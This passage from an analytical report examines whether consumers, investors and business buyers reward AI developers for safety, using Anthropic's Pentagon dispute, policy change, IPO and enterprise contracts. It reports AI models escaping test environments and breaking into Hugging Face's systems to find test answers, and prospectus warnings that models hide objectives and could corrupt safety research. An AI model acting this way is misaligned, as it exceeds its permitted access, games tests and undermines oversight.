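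The signal was therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic would turn down an important customer over something it considered wrong, but not that Claude was less dangerous than ChatGPT. Claude was the same model on February 28 as two days earlier, and Amodei's argument about weapons was that models like his own made too many mistakes.

Limits on use can still improve safety performance, because keeping an unreliable model out of a weapon prevents harm even if the model itself doesn't change. But Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. If one of them provides a similar model for the same purpose, Anthropic will have kept to its principles, but its refusal won't have made anyone safer.

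Some users may also have misunderstood the stand, whereas the shoppers in the Fair Trade experiment mostly knew what they were rewarding. Lee describes it as a refusal to partner with the military, but Anthropic was already a partner and wanted to remain one. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anyone who left ChatGPT for Claude to avoid a company with military ties moved to one with a longer history of them.

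### How the two contracts compare

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. Neither contract is public in full, but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes some clauses from OpenAI's contract, and Lin's order describes Anthropic's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use within Anthropic's usage policy | "All lawful purposes" |
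| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters and staff with security clearance |

Anthropic's wording was stricter because it banned autonomous warfare whether or not the law allowed it, while OpenAI's restriction depends on whether other rules require human control. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of a weapon, OpenAI's clause might no longer apply. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change. The published text cites the main directive on autonomous weapons by date, which supports that reading, but the clause about human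 control refers to law and policy in general.

OpenAI may have been better able to enforce its restrictions. It runs its models in the cloud and can update the filters that check how the Pentagon uses them. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a prohibited use, and its military version of Claude had weaker monitoring than the commercial one.

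Each company thought the other was offering only the appearance of safety. OpenAI wrote that other developers had weakened their models' guardrails and were relying mainly on usage policies. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". Customers could hardly tell who was right, because the models run on classified systems.

OpenAI strengthened its terms soon afterwards. The clauses it first published barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention data the government buys, the gap Amodei had pointed out. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment prohibiting deliberate surveillance with purchased data. It added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

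This is the strongest evidence in the episode for a race to the top, since a rival moved closer to Anthropic's position within days of a public backlash. But the pressure came from employees as well as users. More than 360 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Al Manassa, which also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal was "definitely rushed". Losing researchers might worry OpenAI more than losing a small fraction of its users. The amendment is also a promise about conduct that the public can't observe.

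### The reward from consumers and the penalty from the government

Claude's mobile revenue was about $90 million a month higher in July than in January. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $8.3 million a month. Even if the dispute caused only a tenth of the increase, that tenth would roughly match the revenue from the lost contract. If the Pentagon had done nothing more than choose another supplier, the new revenue might have covered what Anthropic lost by refusing.

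The designation made the refusal far more expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The whole $90 million increase would come to only about $1.1 billion over a year, and much of it had other causes. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were concerned about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

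Anthropic's loss is uncertain. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it has an obvious reason to emphasise its losses in court, and Lin suspended the main restrictions on March 26, before they had their full effect. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, news reports indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. A developer with a less capable product might not have had government interest to protect it.

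The race-to-the-top argument assumes that customers who care about safety want more of it from developers. The Pentagon cared about the safety of its own operations, and it saw Anthropic's limits as a threat to them. The appeals court's majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model would shut down during a military operation. It also treated Anthropic's ability to shape each new version of Claude through training as part of the risk, although developers use the same kind of training to make models safer.

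In the earlier model of real and apparent safety, only a developer caught pretending faces a penalty. In this dispute, the government penalized Anthropic, which kept its limits, while the public rewarded it with downloads. Other developers will have noticed both responses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

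## Investors and AI safety: Anthropic's changed pledge and its stock market listing

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on military use. Customers soon rewarded the company for keeping them. But also on February 24, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the policy's best-known pledge. Investors had more reason than app users to read the new policy, because they were deciding what the whole company was worth. Members of the public could buy shares from November, when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq.

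### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, and to wait until it caught up. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

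Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Weigh the risks and decide |
| If rivals carry on regardless | Pause anyway, except in an extreme emergency | Rivals' conduct counts in the decision |
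| What the company publishes | The safety levels and the safeguards for each | Regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company couldn't put some of the safeguards in place without government help. Kaplan denied that commercial pressure was behind the change.

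Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read a draft and told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign of how well the world was preparing for AI catastrophes. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company but troubling if the whole industry adopts it. If every developer will pause only when its rivals do, none will pause first. The race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe works this way. The 2023 pledge was supposed to prevent this by having one company go first and attract imitators.

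The pledge was also a weak signal by Spence's standard. It placed no burden on Anthropic until a model reached a level for which the company had no safeguards, and Anthropic replaced it before it had forced any publicly known long pause. The companies that dropped their 2020 climate targets did much the same, though most did so silently, whereas Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. Outsiders may even learn more from regular Risk Reports than they did from the old promise.

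Anthropic still describes its strategy as a race to the top. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company wants to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially and "make safety something on which AI companies compete". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps to set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. His remark is an opinion about how a sympathetic community has changed its mind, not a measure of risk. But these researchers are the people best placed to judge a developer's safety work, and if they no longer trust Anthropic, ordinary investors have little basis for trusting it.

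### A higher valuation after the change

Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion twelve days before the new policy. Its next round valued it at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026). An investor who bought in February had more than doubled their money on paper, but that gain alone doesn't show that the market rewarded Anthropic for freeing itself from the pledge.

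Revenue is a much simpler explanation. Companies that grow this fast often report "run-rate" revenue, which is what they would earn in a year at the pace of the latest month or so.

| | February 2026 round | May 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $380 billion | $965 billion |
| Run-rate revenue | $14 billion | About $47 billion |
| Valuation per dollar of run-rate revenue | $27 | $21 |

Revenue grew more than threefold, while the valuation grew only about two and a half times. At February's price per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have been worth nearly $1.3 trillion in May. The new policy may not be why investors paid less, since they usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, and the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic. Revenue grew so much that the valuation would have risen whether investors welcomed the policy change, disliked it or never noticed it.

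Private valuations are a poor measure of how investors react to news. An event study needs a price shortly before the news and another shortly after, but Anthropic's price was negotiated only every few months. Some of the buyers also had other business with the company. The May round included $15 billion from big cloud computing firms, $5 billion of it from Amazon, which earns money by renting computers to Anthropic.

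OpenAI's history has the same problem. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. By the time of Anthropic's May round, OpenAI's last reported valuation was $852 billion, so the crisis didn't stop investors from paying more for the company. But an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so it wasn't a clear case of a board choosing safety over profit, and ChatGPT's growth would have hidden any harm the crisis did to OpenAI's valuation.

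If investors did like the new policy, they rewarded a developer for promising less, which would be worse for the race to the top than if they had ignored the policy.

### Safety in the prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus describing its business and what could go wrong. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it because it is a legal document, unlike a blog post about safety. It covers the company's risks to the people buying its shares, which aren't the same as its risks to everyone.

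Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's identity from the first page. It describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and gives its purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". On the day of the listing, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage. Safety is a selling point of a kind here, but neither statement includes a figure for how much business it brings in.

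Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, read the full document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. A company seeking investors has an obvious reason to do this. If investors were attracted by expensive caution, Anthropic would have had a reason to emphasize both.

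On danger, the prospectus is still unlike any ordinary company's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports these warnings among about 94 pages of risks:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that some of Anthropic's own staff share.
- Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could corrupt the work meant to catch it.
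- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, and the company may get worse at measuring whether they are safe.
- A catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer could pay, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could.

The last of these is Askell and colleagues' old objection to relying on the courts, and it now appears in a document addressed to shareholders. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a purely selfish investor has no reason to pay to prevent damage beyond that.

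Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He points out that the warnings take up about 30% of the filing's text, yet present harms such as job losses and rogue AI as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants a second document on the harms to everyone else. Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. This duty was meant to concern safety performance rather than disclosure, but in his view Anthropic's reports so far describe effort more than results.

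Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety could hurt its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, citing Axios). Possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. The company said it still expected to keep speaking out. It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, and that its candour about AI risk could be used against it in court.

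Talking openly about danger can hurt a developer in politics, in sales and in lawsuits, regardless of how safe its models are. A quieter company with identical models would avoid most of this harm, which gives developers a reason to say less about risk even when they are doing a good deal about it.

### A threshold in the way of the business plan

A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus to add that it might "imminently" reach what its scaling policy calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Claude may soon speed up the company's own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

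According to Mowshowitz, the same kind of progress is central to Anthropic's business plan. The company expects to use AI to build better AI, and told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on the practice. They included a researcher who had resigned from the company in September.

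A conflict like this would show whether safety commitments hold up under pressure from shareholders. In simpler cases, such as a chatbot that invents legal advice, safety work improves the product. Here, investors have been told that the company cannot do without the same activity that its safety policy singles out for extra care. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company but regards slowing frontier development as something the whole industry would have to do together. That position follows directly from version 3.0.

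### Who can delay a release

In most public companies, shareholders elect the board, which can replace the chief executive. Anthropic is structured so that buyers of its ordinary shares have very little say.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it doesn't oblige them to turn down any particular profit. In June, before the prospectus appeared, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

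Control is divided among several classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote on most matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than founders | Votes on a few matters only |

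The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its current members include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, and experts in global health, national security and physics. The trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they seem well suited to running a company but not very well suited to judging AI safety.

Anthropic's founders and staff could together stop the trust from controlling the board. The trust picks four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to pick the other three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a special procedure for one of the trust's four seats. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and send the question to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the trust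 would have chosen three directors, the same number as the founders.

Whether that strengthens or weakens safety depends on the staff. Employees might vote to protect a cautious director, but many of them probably also own shares. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. The board's formal authority had little effect once both staff and investors opposed the board.

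*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a Fortune commentary by Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, describes how decisions about a particular model start below the board. Anthropic's staff check each new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict it or keep it from general release. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. According to Sharma, both the board and the trust need to approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create most of the danger.

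That last rule does limit the most tempting excuse in version 3.0. Ordinarily, though, the person who makes the final decision on a delay also has to explain a missed revenue target.

Outside shareholders can hardly enforce any of this, whether they want more safety or less. Sharma notes that suing over the trust's terms requires an investor or group to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case. Even a tenth of the shares sold in the listing would have cost about $8 billion, and the rule also counts all other voting shares except those of the founders and trustees.

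Sharma also suggests asking the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would do to the company. Anthropic could survive one. By Mowshowitz's reading of the accounts, it had about $131 billion before the listing, and it expected to net about $117 billion from it. Losing revenue equal to the third quarter's $17.0 billion would use up roughly 7% of the combined total. Delaying a model would cost far less, because customers would keep paying for the old ones.

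The pressure comes from Anthropic's future need to raise money. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and can't pay for that with what it has. If it has to raise another $100 billion by selling shares, and a cautious decision has lowered the share price by 10%, it must sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. Investors can therefore influence the company by paying less for its shares, even though they don't control its board.

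### The share price since November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The 980 million shares in the offering were worth $81 billion at that price. An option for the banks to sell more shares and a private sale to business partners took the total above $119 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google invested about $10 billion and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. Google's purchase also reduced the amount Anthropic could ask it for later. These buyers have good reasons to want Anthropic to grow that are unrelated to its safety.

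The price has been extremely unstable since then.

| Date | Anthropic's closing price | Change in the day | The market that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price | Nasdaq Composite −2.3% |
| November 20 | $88.91 | −8.5% | Wider sell-off in AI shares |
| November 27 | About $92 | +11.0% | Nasdaq Composite +2.3% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% | Nasdaq Composite +1.5% |

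The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and lost much of the gain within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell the next day, as investors were selling AI companies generally. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026), written before that day's close, reports that fund manager Cathie Wood's firm had bought $90.8 million of the shares and that she spoke of "climbing a wall of worry". The price then dropped as low as $73.85 before recovering.

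EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) connects the November 27 jump with a good day for shares, especially those of chip makers. But the market can account for only part of it. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the index's rise would account for less than 5 of the 11 percentage points. On the same assumption, it would account for about 3 of the 16 points gained on November 30, when chip shares rose again, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

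Something else was moving the price, but it is hard to say what. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) places the recovery amid arguments about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. Those proposals concern safety, but they also bear on growth for shareholders, since a slowdown could delay Anthropic's next products or hold back its competitors. A price change can't show which of these issues investors had in mind.

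Commentators' explanations were mostly about money, as they had been before the listing. After news of slower third-quarter growth, a prediction market on Anthropic's value fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, who thought the fall was small because traders already knew the company had been through a difficult period. The prospectus's warnings about human extinction did not deter buyers, but many of them had heard such warnings from Amodei for years. Known information shouldn't move a price, so the lack of alarm is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks.

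### What happened on December 4

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents escaped from test environments. Anthropic's shares fell sharply that day, which could be read as a rare case of investors punishing a developer for a safety failure.

The order of events spoils the story. In New York time:

1. Early in the session, the shares reached a record $124.17.
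2. By 9:47 a.m., they were at $114.44, down 5.45% from the previous close, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.
3. At 10:07, 东方财富网's *Anthropic日内跌幅扩大至7%* (2026) had them down 7%.
4. At 1:02 p.m., the same site carried a news flash about the investigation, *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

The 7% fall came about three hours before that flash. A Reuters item carried by the Cypriot news service ΚΥΠΕ, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), came later still. Some traders may have seen Bloomberg's report sooner or heard rumours, but the morning's fall can be explained without the investigation. The price had risen 46% in little more than a week, from about $83 to $121, and some investors were probably selling to take their profit.

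Investors also had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares that was unrelated to its conduct. The company was due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and funds that track the index have to hold its shares regardless of how careful it is about safety. Traders often buy before these funds do.

A proper event study of that day isn't possible yet. Dorfleitner and colleagues used 100 trading days to learn how each share normally moved, and Anthropic's had traded for only ten. Its price had already moved by 8%, 11% and 16% in single sessions, so a 7% fall was not unusual. OpenAI would have been the natural comparison, but its shares weren't publicly traded.

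Even a clear fall on news of the investigation could have reflected either doubts about Anthropic's control over its agents or only concern about fines and restrictions in Europe. The greenwashing cases suggest the second, since investors in those cases reacted most when an accusation involved a broken law or a financial cost.

### Evidence from companies that use AI

Anthropic alone provides little evidence, because it is one developer with two weeks of prices. Ceccarelli and Renjie (2026) studied a larger sample of companies around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when investors suddenly had to consider how powerful AI would affect every business. Companies with low ESG scores then did worse than those with high scores by roughly 4 percentage points, and the pattern was strongest among the companies most exposed to AI.

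They explain this with a model of tail risk, the small chance of a very large loss. AI makes some disasters more likely, such as a system discriminating against thousands of customers or leaking their data. A company that manages its risks well loses less when one happens. Once investors expect more such disasters, they pay less for the companies that would lose the most, even before anything goes wrong.

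Suppose an AI disaster would wipe out 60% of a careless company's value and 10% of a careful one's. If investors put the chance of a disaster at 2%, the careless company should be worth 1 percentage point less (2% of the 50-point difference). A 4-point gap from expected losses alone would require them to put the chance at 8%. A lower chance would produce the same gap if the disaster came when other investments were falling too, because investors particularly dislike losing money then.

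This would be good news for the race to the top, since investors would be rewarding caution before any harm occurs. It also fits the sustainability cases, where investors cared about losses that fall on the company itself, as they do in the model. The comparison by exposure makes the finding persuasive. Low-scoring companies differ from high-scoring ones in many ways that could have hurt their shares after 2022, but most of those differences wouldn't matter more for the companies closest to AI.

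Ceccarelli and Renjie used Altman's dismissal in November 2023 as a further check, reasoning that news about who controls a leading developer should also change how investors think about AI's risks. The dismissal is harder to interpret than ChatGPT's release because investors might have seen it as a sign of either effective oversight or chaos at the company, and it was reversed within four days.

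There are two larger obstacles to applying the result to AI developers. First, the study leaves out technology companies. It covers banks, shops and manufacturers that might use AI, and their shareholders have no reason to care whether a software supplier raises the risk of a global catastrophe. Second, the study uses ESG scores to judge how well companies are managed, although these scores follow promises more closely than results. Investors may therefore have been paying for the appearance of good management. The finding shows that investors can put a price on AI risk, but they may be using an unreliable measure of it.

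### Lasting value or a tolerated story

Safety plausibly makes a developer worth more. A single disaster could end the company, so long-term owners should want it to be careful. Businesses are more likely to build on a model that behaves predictably, and able researchers may prefer to work for a company that they think takes the risks seriously. On this view, the trust and the founders' votes protect shareholders from their own impatience, and investors who bought shares despite those arrangements accepted sensible terms. Ceccarelli and Renjie's result fits this view, at least for the part of the risk that a company bears itself.

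Investors may instead have tolerated the talk of safety because the business was growing so quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. With growth that fast, buyers would probably have accepted almost any board structure and any number of warnings. Gantchev and colleagues found something similar with Morningstar's globe ratings, which attracted money only until investors noticed that the better-rated funds weren't earning more.

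The record so far fits the second reading somewhat better. It doesn't show investors paying extra for a safer model, and Anthropic dropped its most expensive promise before they had to bear the cost. But investors haven't punished caution either, because the company hasn't yet visibly given up a large amount of revenue for safety since its shares began trading. Its growth is already slowing, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for several months while a rival sells a similar one, its share price will be a much better guide to what investors think safety is worth than anything since November.

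## Business buyers of AI: contracts, certificates and insurance

Businesses should be better judges of AI safety than people who download an app or buy shares. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can lose customers or face a lawsuit when the chatbot gives bad advice. Its lawyers and security staff can also question a developer before the company signs a contract. If any buyers can make real safety profitable for developers, businesses probably can.

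### What companies look for

Surveys are a poor guide to what these buyers value. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) points out that the two most cited surveys come from investment firms with a stake in the results, since Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz's survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covered technology chiefs at 100 very large companies. According to The Decoder, 78% of the companies were using OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% Anthropic's, so at least 22% were using both. An independent panel of about 1,000 companies gave higher figures, near 85% and 55%.

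A company that uses two developers can more easily reward the safer one, because it can shift work between them without finding a new supplier. But usage figures don't show why a company chose a model. Slator's *Crowdin Survey Enterprise AI Use* gives more direct evidence of buyers' priorities. Crowdin surveyed 152 business users of AI translation, and they cared more about security and governance than about finding one best model. The survey covers a narrow field in which Crowdin has a commercial interest, since it sells translation software.

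Anthropic's prospectus suggests that customers don't always welcome caution. The company warned investors that delaying or restricting a model to test it further could hurt its customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Some public bodies ask AI vendors to fill in a standard factsheet before a purchase. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), researchers interviewed local government staff about one such factsheet. The researchers had noticed that some vendors struggled with parts of the form, and they asked whether staff had the expertise to evaluate each answer. A buyer without that expertise can confirm only that the vendor has answered.

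Contracts are better evidence, since they record what buyers accepted. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that OpenAI's standard business contract limits what the company owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. He writes that other frontier developers offer similar terms, typically with no promise about how well the model will perform. Under such a limit, a company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through a model's mistake could recover at most 4% of its loss.

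Allen adds that large companies routinely report accepting terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the practical alternative is to do without frontier AI. These companies put capability ahead of protection. Buyers' priorities can be tentatively ranked with a capable model first, data security second and the developer's record on wider risks last. Price and reliability probably belong in between, but there is too little evidence to order them.

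OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google do accept one kind of legal risk by covering their customers against intellectual property claims, such as a lawsuit over copied text. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus discloses some indemnities with no upper limit. The standard protection doesn't cover injuries, discrimination or what an AI agent does on its own.

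A promise to pay for those harms would be a good signal in Spence's sense. If one developer's agents cause ten times as much damage as another's, the same promise costs the first developer ten times as much. A buyer could therefore learn something about the agents' safety by seeing which developer was willing to make the promise, without inspecting either model.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

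In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for defence. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote about the incident in September.

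OpenAI's customers had little financial reason to prevent this, because the damage fell on someone else. A business loses money directly when a model leaks its data or gives its staff wrong advice, but not when the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital.

The law can make businesses pay for some of the harm their AI does to outsiders. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger its chatbot had misled. Job applicants have sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its algorithms discriminated against them. Once outsiders can sue, a business that uses AI has a reason to protect them. It has much less reason when the victims can't trace the harm to one company, or when the damages would be more than any company could pay.

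This is why business demand might improve only the safety that businesses experience themselves. A customer would gain almost nothing from choosing a developer that makes a global catastrophe slightly less likely, as in the earlier example of the 10-cent benefit. Customers looking for the safest supplier would also reward a developer for keeping a new safety method secret. Giving the method to rivals could protect far more people, but then it would no longer distinguish the developer's product.

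Some methods reduce harm both to the customer and to the public. Suppose an AI agent diverts a customer's computing power to a task that nobody authorised. The customer has to pay the bill, so it will prefer a developer that prevents this. The same behaviour would be an early warning of a model that people can't control, so preventing it could protect everyone. Better defences against hijacked agents could also protect both the customer and the public.

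How much business demand for safety also protects outsiders depends on the safety method. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with biological weapons does nothing for a travel agency, and it may irritate a drug company if the model refuses its legitimate questions. A developer could also stop an agent from wasting money on routine tasks without learning whether it would behave well with much greater power. Business demand therefore probably protects outsiders somewhat as a by-product, mostly through the control and security of agents, but does little to prevent deliberate misuse.

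### Who pays for safety training in Tsoy's model

Even for ordinary accidents, businesses and developers have to settle who will pay to prevent them. Tsoy's model of a language model provider and several travel agencies makes the problem precise. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each agency separately negotiates a fee for using the model.
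3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each sale is

a + b / D^β.

Here a is the accident cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. D is the amount of useful safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces those costs. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable accident costs.

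The agency's own data is more relevant to its chatbot than the provider's. Tsoy represents this as D = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples from the agency, n is the number from the provider and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth as much as 100 from the agency.

Each agency has a target for D, beyond which more data would cost more than it saves. If the target is 150 and the provider has supplied the equivalent of 100, the agency adds 50. If the provider raises its share to 140, the agency adds only 10, and the chatbot is as safe as before. The provider's extra work saves the agency money, but it makes the chatbot safer only once the provider's share passes 150.

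Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar holidays, at 0.8 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1. By Tsoy's formulas, an agency gains about 3.7 times as much from a cut in its own accident costs as the whole industry does, because most of its gain comes out of its rivals' profits. If β is 1, it aims for about 1.9 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profits.

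But more competition can also lower safety targets, because each additional agency reduces the others' sales and leaves them with less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider may skip safety training even when it is worth more to the agencies than it costs. Suppose some extra training costs the provider $100,000 and is worth $30,000 to each of the five agencies, or $150,000 in total. If the provider can negotiate a fee equal to half of each agency's gain, it earns $75,000 and loses $25,000 on the training. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss between them. But each one negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to spend, so none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit. With ten such clients, the provider would earn $150,000 and do the training.

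In a short extension of the model, Tsoy finds that adding providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This counts against a race to the top, in which providers would become safer to keep agencies from leaving for a safer rival, but the extension largely assumes the result. In its simplest version, agencies are randomly assigned their first provider, so no provider can win clients by being safer.

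The model also suggests that it doesn't matter how a contract divides the existing liability, because a provider that has to pay for accidents charges higher fees to make up for it, and everyone invests as before. This assumes the agencies know how safe the AI is. When they don't, a provider can save money by secretly skimping on safety unless it has to pay for accidents, so the 12-month limit in real contracts probably matters more than it would in the model.

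Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The formula describes frequent, fairly small accidents that become steadily rarer with more data, and no such data exists for a disaster that has never happened.

### What a certificate tells a buyer

A buyer that can't inspect a model can ask for a certificate instead. Two of the certificates that companies advertise cover different things. One is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The other is for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

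| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How a company manages AI | How an AI agent behaves, and the controls around it |
| What the assessor examines | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | Results from thousands of hostile test scenarios, and evidence of the company's controls |
| Who does it | An outside certification body | AIUC runs the tests, and an outside auditor collects the evidence |
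| How often | Usually once a year | Agent tests every three months |
| Who pays | The company that wants the certificate | The company that wants the certificate |

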